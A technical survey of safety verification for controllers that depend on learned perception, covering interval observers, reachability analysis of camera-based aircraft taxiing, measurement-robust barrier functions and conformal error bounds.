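Suppose two aircraft are closing head-on at 385 ft/s, as in HorizontalCAS. The estimate is accurate to within 50 ft for range and 20 ft/s for closing speed, and the closing speed changes by at most 2 ft/s each second. If the estimate is two seconds old when it is checked, the centre of the range interval has moved by 770 ft and its half-width has grown to 50 + 40 + 4 = 94 ft. A check that ignores this delay would test a range that is wrong by many times the sensor error. The prediction must also include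 any turn the ownship has made in the meantime. If the delay is uncertain by a quarter of a second, the interval must cover every possible delay, which adds roughly another 100 ft on each side.

The estimator causes some of the delay. Althoff and Rath note that an intersection-based method can start its last step only after the reading arrives, so its result describes a moment that has already passed. To be strictly correct, it needs one more prediction, which took about 0.1 milliseconds in their tests. Observers that use only a gain avoid this problem because they compute the next interval in advance.

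### An empty intersection

If no predicted state fits the new reading, the updated set is empty and at least one assumption was false. The sensor error may have exceeded its bound, the disturbance may have been larger than allowed, the motion model may be wrong, or the starting set may have missed the true state. The empty set doesn't show which assumption failed. Because the system no longer has a valid uncertainty set, the fallback has to take over while the estimator restarts from a set wide enough to be safe.

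This makes a useful fault detector. Lan added constant errors to the data that the car in front transmits, and raised an alarm when a reading fell outside its predicted interval:

| Faulty quantity | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 m | None |
| Speed | 0.12 and 0.2 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Acceleration | None | 1, 2 and −3 m/s² |

The speed results follow from the model, in which the car in front can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so its speed can rise by at most 0.1 m/s in one step. If the car is holding its speed, a false jump of 0.09 m/s looks like ordinary acceleration, but one of 0.12 m/s exceeds that limit.

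The missed acceleration faults were avoidable. Lan's interval for acceleration always ran from −3 to 2 m/s², the car's full range. In the model, acceleration responds gradually to the driver's command, so from zero it can rise by at most 0.2 m/s² or fall by at most 0.3 m/s² in one step. An observer that started each prediction from the previous acceleration reading would have detected all three faults.

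Other faults pass every such test. The earlier sensor has a 4 ft error bound and its state drifts by up to 1 ft per step, so two successive readings can differ by 9 ft without violating an assumption. If the state stands still while the sensor's error grows by 0.5 ft per step, the readings match those of an accurate sensor following a state that moves by 0.5 ft per step, and the intersection never becomes empty. After 20 steps the sensor is wrong by 10 ft, and the true state is at least 6 ft outside the estimated interval. The GPS clocks that drifted by about a metre per minute had faults of this kind. Detecting them requires a second source of information, such as the surveyed positions of the WAAS stations.

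An attacker could create such a drift on purpose. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines the conditions under which a monitor for learned control of mobile radio networks can still evaluate the rule for switching to its fallback when its measurements are corrupted.

### Estimators for learned components, 2024 to 2026

*Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) extends Xiang's type of observer by choosing the gains differently, and applies it to a car's lateral position. Like Xiang, it leaves correcting an unsafe network to future work.

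*From Points to Sets* (2026) combines set-valued estimation with a learned safety test. A neural network encoder maps the state to a more abstract representation, which the controller must keep within safe limits. Earlier methods checked only the encoded estimate. The new method starts from a zonotope around the estimate and searches for a command that is safe for every state in it. A membership check should similarly test the whole uncertainty set against the verified boxes.

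All these methods need a model of the motion, and if the model is inaccurate, the designer must allow for large disturbances. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses neural networks that learn the unknown part of the motion during operation. In its example, the intervals became more than ten times narrower after an initial period, which would let a fault detector react to smaller errors. The learned part needs its own error bound, because any mistake in it affects every later prediction.

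Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, use neither a model of the motion nor recordings of the true state. They fit the sets to noisy input and output data, balancing the size of the sets against how much of the data they cover. The sets contain the true state with a stated probability instead of with certainty.

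## Aircraft taxiing by camera: verifying a controller against its perception errors

Interval observers need a stated bound on sensor error. A neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images has no such bound, and its errors depend on light, shadows and runway markings. Engineers can test the network on labelled images and choose a bound that contains most of the errors. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal start from such a bound and use their method, RoVer-CoRe, to compute whether errors within it can make a taxiing aircraft leave the runway.

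### Steering on two numbers

A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and the network turns each image into two estimates: the sideways offset p̂ from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ̂, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, in radians. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s. Its true offset p and heading error θ change as follows:

*dp/dt = 5 sin θ*

*dθ/dt = tan(a p̂ + b θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44*

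If both estimates are correct, an aircraft 3 m from the centreline and parallel to it turns back at about 2.2° per second. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds, during which it travels about 100 m.

The controller comes from earlier work on the same problem. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used gains of −0.74 and −0.44. A gain of −0.74 degrees per metre equals −0.013 radians per metre.

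### One system with error as its input

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the technique behind RoVer-CoRe, normally looks for the best command at each true state while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance. A controller that sees only an estimate can't play this game, because it doesn't know the true state. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the controller in advance and join it to the camera and the estimator:

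*dx/dt = f(x, π(q(o(x), e), d))*

Here o turns the true state x into an image, q turns the image into an estimate with perception error e, π turns the estimate into a command, and f describes how the aircraft moves under that command and a disturbance d. Because π fixes the command, the only free inputs are d and e, and the analysis assumes an opponent chooses both. The taxi model has no disturbance, so the opponent chooses only e.

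Lin and colleagues then remove the images from the analysis as well, by writing the estimate as x̂ = x + e and requiring only that each component of the error e stay within a fixed limit. The limits cover every error the network makes if they are large enough, but they also allow the largest error everywhere on the runway, even if the network makes it in only one place.

The computation works backwards from the end of the 20 seconds:

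1. Give each state a margin, such as 10 − |p|, which is zero or negative once the aircraft has failed.
2. At the final moment, set the value V of each state to its margin.
3. One small step earlier, find the error that leads to the next state with the lowest V. The new V is that value or the current margin, whichever is smaller.
4. Repeat until the start of the run.

V is then the smallest margin that errors can produce from each state. The states where V is zero or less form the unsafe set, from which some sequence of errors takes the aircraft off the runway.

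Step 3 is easy for this controller because the tangent rises steadily over the relevant angles. The worst errors are therefore always at their limits, with signs that turn the aircraft the wrong way. The published formula has "sin" where it needs "sign". The search over errors is exact, unlike the cell-based analysis of HorizontalCAS, so an unsafe result comes with a specific sequence of errors that causes the failure.

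### Verified at 99.68%, unsafe at 99.7%

Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from the X-Plane flight simulator and set limits that contain a chosen share of them, called the coverage. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and parallel to it is verified safe up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, errors within the limits can take the aircraft off the runway.

These figures may be more precise than the evidence justifies. If the test set had 10,000 images, for example, 32 errors would lie outside the 0.9968 limits, and random sampling alone could easily change that number by ten. The solver also works on a grid with points 0.22 m apart sideways and 0.56° apart in heading. A strict guarantee would need a bound on the numerical error the grid introduces.

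A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the two errors combine. For small angles, constant errors make the aircraft settle on a line parallel to the centreline. If both errors push the same way, that line is

*|e_p| + 34 |e_θ|*

metres away, with the heading error e_θ in radians. One degree of heading error thus moves the aircraft as far as 0.6 m of position error. Errors of about 3 m and 12° together would take it to the 10 m limit.

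With the original gains, the aircraft gets 99.9% of the way to this line within 20 seconds, and errors that vary within the same limits can't push it any further in that time. The worst case is therefore a constant bias, not the alternating errors of the HorizontalCAS analysis.

### Retuning the gains

Lin and colleagues repeated the computation for many pairs of gains at a coverage of 0.997 and found pairs that keep the aircraft on the runway. These pairs change only how the controller responds to the network's errors.

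They also examined two pairs that fail. With a high gain on the sideways offset, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong. With a high gain on heading, it drifts off course while the estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

The simplified calculation accounts for both failures. The number 34 is the heading gain divided by the offset gain, so raising the heading gain amplifies heading errors. Doubling the offset gain halves it to 17, but the aircraft then swings past its target line. Errors that change sign in time with the swings can push the aircraft about 20% further than constant errors. The best gains depend on which of the two errors is larger, so a designer has to measure the errors before tuning.

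### Coverage of images and safety of runs

A coverage of 0.9968 describes single images, but the aircraft has to stay on the runway for a whole run. If errors were independent from one image to the next, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit in *n* images would be 1 − 0.9968ⁿ:

| Images per second | Images in 20 s | Chance of at least one error outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6% |
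| 10 | 200 | 47% |
| 30 | 600 | 85% |

The lowest rate comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), an earlier study of the same taxi problem. At ten images per second, coverage would have to be 99.995% per image to keep all the errors within their limits in 99% of runs. If the 0.9968 coverage applies to each of the two errors separately, both could be within their limits in as few as 99.36% of images, and the share of runs with an error outside its limits could rise from 47% to 72%.

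If an error exceeds the limits, the guarantee no longer holds, but the run doesn't necessarily fail. In the simplified model, misreading the offset by 10 m for a tenth of a second moves the aircraft by at most about 0.1 m. The same error moves it about 1 m if it lasts a full second, and 10 m if it lasts 20 seconds.

If the error instead stayed the same throughout each run, only 0.32% of runs, or about one in 310, would contain an error outside the limits, but that error would last all 20 seconds and could take the aircraft off the runway. Independent errors with the same coverage figure would break the assumption in almost half of the runs but do little harm.

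Coverage also doesn't limit how large the uncovered errors can be, and it holds only for conditions like those in the test images.

### Shadows, darkness and intersections

TaxiNet, a similar network developed by Boeing, made persistent errors in tests. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an early version in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the true values instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time.

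The system did badly in the early morning and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow crossed the image. Turning off shadows in the simulator removed the afternoon problem. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. At the later model's speed of 5 m/s, crossing a stretch this long takes 30 seconds, which is longer than the period Lin and colleagues verified.

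Retraining on more varied images cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6% in the best case, but that network still failed at the intersection. Its measured coverage could still be high if the test set contained few images of intersections.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculated how much persistence matters. They sorted TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark ones and counted how often the network confused one position or heading category with another. It classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in two stretches of 20 steps each, if it starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability:

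| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of pooling all the images. This figure is ten times the correct value for a bright run and a little over half the correct value for a dark run.

Even the separate figures may understate the problem, because the model draws a new error at every step within each lighting condition. In the dark images, the network's mistakes tend to go in one direction. For an aircraft that was centred and straight, it gave the correct reading 499 times, one false heading 621 times and the other 14 times. If something that stays in view, such as a shadow, causes these mistakes, the same mistake will recur from image to image and the controller will keep steering the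 same way.

### A rover that turns on its headlights

Lin and colleagues also studied a rover that drives among obstacles at 1 m/s, inspired by NASA's Endurance concept for exploring the Moon at night. The rover estimates its movement from camera images, which works poorly in the dark. In the model, the limits on its position error grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and the limits on its heading error grow by 0.02 radians per second. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

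One controller is a table of commands computed in advance, and the other is a neural network trained to imitate it. For the table, the analysis can list every command that an estimate within the limits could produce. For the network, Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes lower and upper bounds on the output over a box of inputs. The analysis lets the opponent choose any command between these bounds. The network may be unable to produce some of these commands, so the computed unsafe set can be too large, but it leaves out no unsafe states. The set was consistently larger for the network than for the table, partly because the network imitates the table imperfectly and partly because the bounds are loose.

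The headlight rule takes two computations. The first finds the unsafe set for a rover with exact state estimates. The second treats that set as forbidden and finds, for each starting state, how soon growing estimation errors could drive the rover into it. That is the longest the rover can safely drive in the dark. When the time runs out, the rover turns on its lights and knows its state exactly, and it is still outside the first computation's unsafe set.

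In simulation, the rule kept the rover safe when it started from points that had led to collisions in the dark, and still let it drive without lights for long periods. The lights came on slightly earlier with the neural network than with the table.

The rover gets a better estimate and keeps its controller, whereas in the same situation the hybrid ACAS Xu controller would switch to its table and DAIDALUS would alert a pilot.

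Assuming that the error resets to zero is optimistic. A system that estimates movement by comparing successive images accumulates small errors, and better light slows their growth but does not remove existing ones. To correct them, the rover would have to recognise a landmark with a known position. If some error remained after each reset, the same method would work with an unsafe set computed for that error, but the rover could not stay in the dark as long.

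### Random sampling and set-based verification

Lin and colleagues compared their result for the table controller with random simulation, running 10,000 journeys from each starting state with errors drawn uniformly from within the limits. The simulations missed many states from which the exact analysis found a possible collision, even though the estimated unsafe set stopped changing after about a tenth of the journeys, which would normally suggest a large enough sample.

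Random errors mostly cancel out, but the worst case may require every error to push the aircraft in the same direction. If a journey involves 20 independent errors, the chance that all of them have one particular sign is about one in a million, and they would also have to be large. Searching for the worst error at each step is therefore a more efficient way to find the worst case than drawing more random samples.

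The other comparison was with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that tracks sets of states. Both tools analysed the same small network with one round obstacle and fixed errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.1 radians, which are the limits the rover reaches after five seconds in the dark. The volumes below combine position and heading:

| Time horizon | Unsafe set, RoVer-CoRe | Unsafe set, NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
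|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

NNV encloses the set in a box after every step, so excess states accumulate, as they did with the whole cells in the HorizontalCAS analysis. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to this accumulation. The last column, which is not in their paper, suggests another reason. Both unsafe sets include the obstacle itself, which has a volume of 19.7, and this shared volume brings the ratio much closer to 1 at short horizons. With the obstacle excluded, NNV's set is about four times as large as the other from the start.

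A tighter NNV setting without the boxes reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but was impractical for longer horizons. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

The grid is also RoVer-CoRe's main weakness. With 101 values for each of three variables, it has about a million points. Two more variables would bring it to more than ten billion.

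### Barrier conditions with an error bound

Control barrier functions need no such grid. A barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, like the margin 10 − |p|. A runtime filter changes the controller's command *u* as little as possible while keeping the margin from shrinking too fast:

*F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −α(B(x))*

F is the rate at which the margin changes without any command, G is the effect of the command on that rate, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = B, for example, a margin of 2 m may shrink at no more than 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m at no more than 0.5 m/s. At the edge, where the margin is zero, it must not shrink.

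The condition uses the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, wanted one command that satisfies it at every state in the uncertainty set. Checking every state is hard, so they check only the estimate and subtract a penalty for an error of up to ε:

*F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(B(x̂))*

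L_F, L_α and L_G limit how fast F, α(B) and G change with the state. A command that satisfies this condition at the estimated state also satisfies the original condition at the true state.

When the error is large, there may be no such command. Each unit of command strength improves the left-hand side by at most ‖G(x̂)‖ but adds a penalty of εL_G. Suppose ‖G(x̂)‖ is 1 and L_G is 4 per metre. With an error bound of 0.1 m, each unit gives a net improvement of at most 0.6. At 0.25 m there is no improvement, and at 0.3 m a stronger command makes the left-hand side worse. With errors this large, the same command might help in one possible state and do harm in another. The filter's best option is then to send no command, and the condition holds only if the system is safe enough without one.

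This problem disappears if the command has the same effect in every state, because L_G is then zero and a strong enough command always satisfies the condition. But real motors and brakes have limits, so the condition can still fail.

Dean and colleagues suggest letting the filter violate the condition for a large penalty, so that it always returns a command, but the guarantee no longer holds when the condition is violated. They tested the stricter condition, without needing violations, on a simulated Segway (a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle) with a camera-based estimator. The Segway left its safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the stricter one. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so strictly speaking the guarantee didn't cover that run.

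*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested the condition on a real Segway that had to stop before a line 2 m from the origin of its starting area. The test assumed a position error of up to 0.4 m. With the ordinary filter, the Segway's true position crossed the line while its estimated position stayed behind it. With the error bound included, both positions stayed behind the line. The filter also simulated a backup controller one second ahead to make sure a safe manoeuvre remained available. Both research groups estimated some of the L constants by sampling, which can miss the steepest change and make the penalty too small.

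### Barrier conditions built without a bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, replace the penalty with one that doesn't depend on the size of the error:

*F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + α(B(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖G(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖G(x̂)‖²*

The designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. The right-hand side is zero wherever the command has no effect, so if the ordinary condition has a solution and commands are unlimited, this condition also has one.

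The designer still needs the error bound to work out what the filter guarantees. An error in the estimate changes the command, and γ₁ is the largest change for which the guarantee still holds for the original safe set. Suppose the command changes by at most 4 units per metre of error, both γ values are 1 and α(B) = B. An error of 0.25 m then leaves the original guarantee in place. With an error of 0.5 m, the filter guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set, whose edge is at B = −0.25. With 1 m, the edge is at B = −2.25. If B is the distance in metres to the runway's edge, the aircraft could go 2.25 m past it. The condition always has a solution, but a large error can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

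Higher γ values don't always help, because they can make the command more sensitive to the estimate. They also make the system more cautious. In one simulation with both γ values set to 2, a robot stayed near the middle of a corridor and did not follow its planned path, even though the error was small.

In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust γ₁ and γ₂ while the robot moves. The filter samples states around the estimate, computes the command for each and picks the values that keep the guaranteed set closest to the original. On a tracked robot driving around obstacles on a raised platform, this kept the robot safe and closest to its path. Fixed values also kept it safe but made it more cautious. A version that relaxed the values far from obstacles was safe in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real robot, where the estimation error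 changed over time. The robot fell off the platform when both values were set to zero.

The error bound in these tests was a 95% confidence interval from the robot's own estimator. If errors were independent, at least one of 200 readings would almost certainly fall outside the interval. The sampled states can also miss the state where the command changes most. The successful runs are good evidence that the adjustment works, but the tests don't meet the theorem's conditions.

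### Acting on the riskiest state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) changes the controller's input and leaves the controller itself unchanged. For each camera-based estimate, the method computes a set of possible true states and passes the riskiest one to the controller. In cruise control, that is usually the state in which the car in front is closest. The correction restored safety in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system became unsafe. Journeys took only 2.8% longer on average.

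The method suits cruise control because braking is the right response to a shorter distance. It would help less with an intruder that may be slightly to the left or right, because the two states are equally risky and call for opposite turns. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 scenarios may have failed because the computed sets, which they learned from data, did not always contain the true state.

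## Bounding a perception network's error: conformal prediction and camera geometry

The barrier conditions and corrections for camera-based controllers require a bound on the perception error. Engineers can derive one from errors measured in past runs, the camera's geometry, or a second network that imitates the camera. These approaches differ mainly in what they assume about the images the system will receive.

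### A quantile of past errors

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a bound on the next one. An engineer runs the network on labelled data that played no part in its training, records the errors and sorts them. For N errors and an allowed miss rate α, the bound is the error at position

*⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉*

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the next error arises under the same conditions as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so within the bound. The errors only have to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, and they don't have to follow a bell curve.

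The position can't exceed N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. A 95% bound needs at least 19 errors, and a bound with α = 2 × 10⁻⁷, the value allowed in a satellite-guided landing, needs about five million.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. A set of 99 errors may contain few large ones, which makes the 95th smallest error too low a bound. If the errors are independent, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90% of future errors.

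A membership check accepts only some estimates, and errors can exceed the bound more often among those than among all estimates. Suppose 5% of all estimates have errors above the bound and the check accepts 20% of all estimates. If all the bad estimates land in the verified region, a quarter of the accepted ones have errors above the bound.

### One sample per run

Successive images in a run tend to produce similar errors, so they aren't independent samples. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) record only the largest error in each run and take the quantile of these maxima. The resulting bound holds for a whole new run at once, unlike the per-image coverage in the taxiing study.

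Their example is a simulated vehicle that steers between round obstacles using noisy position readings. They took the largest error from each of 500 runs and used the 476th smallest of these values, 0.0742, as the radius. In a new run under the same conditions, the error stays within this radius at every sampling time with a probability of at least 95%. Computing a separate bound for each time step would mean dividing the allowed 5% failure probability among the steps. With 90 steps, each gets 0.056%, which requires at least 1,799 runs, compared with at least 19 for the single bound.

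The radius affects how cautiously the safety filter steers, and the steering may affect the errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore collect new runs with the updated filter and recalibrate until the radius stops changing. In their example, the steering commands cancel out of the error, so repeating the calibration made no difference. However, a camera's errors usually depend on where the vehicle goes.

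### A separate bound for each region

A single error radius is easy to use but often much too large. Images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner's readings change abruptly near a corner, so a run's largest error usually comes from a few difficult states. The single radius applies that error everywhere, and the excess accumulates in reachability analysis.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into boxes and give each its own bound:

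1. For each calibration run that visits box *i*, find the largest error that occurred there.
2. Give the box a share αᵢ of the total allowed miss rate, which is 5% in their tests.
3. Take the conformal quantile of the maxima at level 1 − αᵢ. This is the box's bound, ηᵢ.

Each maximum covers all the time a run spends in the box, so the method divides the miss rate only among the boxes, not among time steps. The shares add up to 5%, so all the errors in a new run stay within their boxes' bounds with a probability of at least 95%.

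A genetic algorithm chooses the boxes and their shares. It starts with 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of those it kept. A division scores well if the bounds are small in the boxes that runs visit often and early, since an early excess has longer to grow. The algorithm uses different runs from the ones that set the final bounds, because otherwise it could pick boxes that happened to have small errors, and the 95% guarantee would no longer hold. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), a preliminary version, used fixed shares.

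The reachability analysis tracks the true state. Whenever that state is in box *i*, the analysis assumes the controller may receive any reading within ηᵢ of the correct value. If the set of possible states overlaps several boxes, the analysis splits into one branch per box. The number of branches grows quickly, so the program can enclose each group of branches with nearby centres in one larger set.

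The researchers first tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The table compares several numbers of regions with the best result from an earlier method, which computes a different bound for each time step:

| Bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Widest single step | Hours to verify | Test runs within bounds |
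|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.50 | 0.434 | 96 | 95.2% |
| 3 regions | 6.02 | 0.202 | 100 | 96.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.25 | 0.166 | 111 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.114 | 283 | 94.8% |
| One per time step | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |

With two regions, the sets were much wider than with the time-based method. With seven regions, they were 21% narrower, but verification took almost six times as long. The printed set-up divides the starting positions into 200 intervals of width 0.0001, which would cover only a fifth of the stated range, so the intended width is probably 0.0005.

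The region-based method's advantage nearly disappeared on a model racing car that turns a corner using a laser scanner. Its reachable sets covered 2.456 m² at best, compared with 2.469 m² for the time-based method, and the verified distance to the wall rose from about 20 to 21 cm. The region-based bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bounds. They exceeded the 95% target because adding up the shares assumes that errors in different boxes never exceed their bounds in the same run.

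Merging branches mattered more here. With a limit of 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours but verified a distance of only 9 cm to the wall. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and verified 21 cm, and raising the limit further did not increase this distance.

### Finding the bound when the true state is unknown

The regional bound depends on the true state. Offline analysis starts from true states, so it can use the bound directly, but a runtime check has only the estimate. Looking up the bound for the estimate's region can give the wrong bound, because the true state may be in a different region.

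Suppose a network's estimate of a taxiing aircraft's position is off by at most 0.5 m when the aircraft is within 5 m of the centreline, and by at most 2 m when it is further out. If the network estimates an offset of 4 m, the 0.5 m bound gives an uncertainty set of 3.5 to 4.5 m, and a check against a verified region that extends to 5 m would pass. But the network could also estimate 4 m for an aircraft that is really 5.8 m out, because the error there can reach 2 m.

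The remedy is to include every state whose own bound allows the current estimate. If H(x) is the bound at true state x, the uncertainty set is

*all x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ H(x).*

In the example, this set consists of 3.5 to 4.5 m and 5 to 6 m, and the check correctly fails. Computing the set takes one intersection per region, and the 95% guarantee still holds because it limits the error at each true state. This extends the work of Geng and colleagues, who use their bounds only offline. If the network estimates fewer quantities than the regions depend on, as in the racing car, the set must include every region that could have produced the reading.

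The set grows most where errors are large, and those places may also be dangerous. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots follow a leader by camera. Their errors grow as the formation approaches the edge of the camera's view, where small errors can violate the safety limits. The method groups states by distance from this edge and calibrates each group separately. If the robots spend a tenth of their time near the edge, a single bound with 99% coverage elsewhere could have 95% coverage overall but only 59% near the edge.

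Another approach to the problem is to compute the bound from the image. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) builds on a version of conformal prediction that divides each calibration error by an uncertainty score for the same image and takes a quantile of these ratios. At runtime, the system multiplies this quantile by the current image's score. With a quantile of 2.5, a score of 0.4 m gives a bound of 1 m, and a score of 1.2 m gives 3 m. The system doesn't need the true state at runtime, but when the network's error grows, the bound widens only if the score rises too.

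### Errors between the tested states

Conformal prediction leaves a small share of errors unbounded. A worst-case bound requires knowing how the error behaves between the tested states, so early work assumed a limit on how fast the error can change. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) takes the error at each training point and adds the distance from that point times the steepest slope observed nearby. If the error is 0.1 m at a training point and changes by at most 0.5 m per metre, it is at most 0.3 m at a state 0.4 m away. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) applies the same idea to a whole set of states, using the largest gap between data points.

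Dean and colleagues also do this calculation in reverse, using their barrier condition to work out how much error a controller tolerates and where to collect more training data. In the example, a tolerance of 0.3 m would require a training point within 0.4 m of every state. The slope is the weak point, because a shadow or reflection between two sampled states can cause a steeper change than any in the data.

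### What a camera model can prove about a runway

For simple scenes, geometry can replace the estimated slope. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears *f*X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. This distance increases with X and decreases with Z, so checking two corners of a box of positions is enough to bound it over the whole box. With *f* = 1,000, X between 19 and 21 m and Z between 980 and 1,020 m, the point must appear between 18.6 and 21.4 pixels from the centre.

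Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, extend this argument to complete images of a runway's edges. They write the camera model as a neural network with hand-chosen weights that draws the edges for any aircraft state. Some pixel values rise with one input and fall with another, which is called mixed monotonicity. The method therefore bounds each pixel value by picking the appropriate end of each input's interval. Where the direction of change may vary within these intervals, it adds a correction based on limits on the slope.

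The estimator uses these results as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions of the runway's end points in the image into boxes of radius δ.
2. For each box, compute which pixels the runway's edges could touch, and blank out all the others.
3. Test whether the remaining pixels form a line with an angle and position possible for that box.
4. Select the box that passes. A conventionally trained network then estimates the aircraft's state from the cleaned image.
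5. If this estimate disagrees with the selected box, replace it with the centre of the box.

The true state and the final estimate both correspond to points in the selected box, so each of their four image coordinates differs by at most 2δ. The Euclidean distance between the two points is therefore at most 4δ, and the error in the aircraft's state is at most 4*L*δ, where *L* is the largest change in state per unit of change in the image. *L* grows quickly with distance. For a runway edge 20 m to the side and *f* = 1,000, one pixel corresponds to about 50 m of forward distance at 1 km and 200 m at 2 km.

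In a small experiment, Santa Cruz and Shoukry pointed an event camera, which records changes in brightness, at a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long, and measured the camera's true position with a motion-capture system. Preparing 27 boxes took about nine hours. They collected 1,320 images but report the estimation error for only two, 0.0777 and 0.045. They say both errors are below the certified bound but give no value for *L*. The tested range was only 0.2 wide in altitude, distance and pitch, so always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of about 0.1. The experiment shows that the filter can find the runway among other objects, but gives little evidence about how accurate its estimates are.

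The proof also assumes that nothing else in view looks like a runway and that no clutter touches the pixels near the runway's edges. A crossing runway, which caused the TaxiNet taxiing network to fail, could violate both conditions. The model assumes a known runway size, a lens without distortion, and an aircraft that pitches but does not roll or yaw.

Geometry can also be used to verify networks that map images directly to commands, without a state estimate. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do this in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describe how each object moves in the image as the state changes. From a range of states, they compute upper and lower bounds on every pixel, then on the command, and then on the next state. This resembles verification on an enlarged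 cell, but with a set of possible images instead of a set of possible estimates.

Estornell and colleagues tested three simulated balancing and swinging tasks with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum and 26 seconds for the double pendulum. The resulting sets remained useful for several steps but became looser over time. A simulated scene consists of separately drawn objects, but they acknowledge that a real scene would need a further guarantee that it matches the simulation.

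### Verifying the controller together with an image generator

A hand-written camera model can't capture every skid mark and patch of light on a real runway. In 2021, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaced the hand-written model with a learned one. A generator network takes the aircraft's offset and heading error, plus two extra numbers that represent other variation, and produces an image of 8 × 16 pixels. The researchers connected its output to the taxiing network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so existing verifiers can handle it.

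They trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images and divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset if its initial heading error is reasonably small. It reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there if that error is below 10°.

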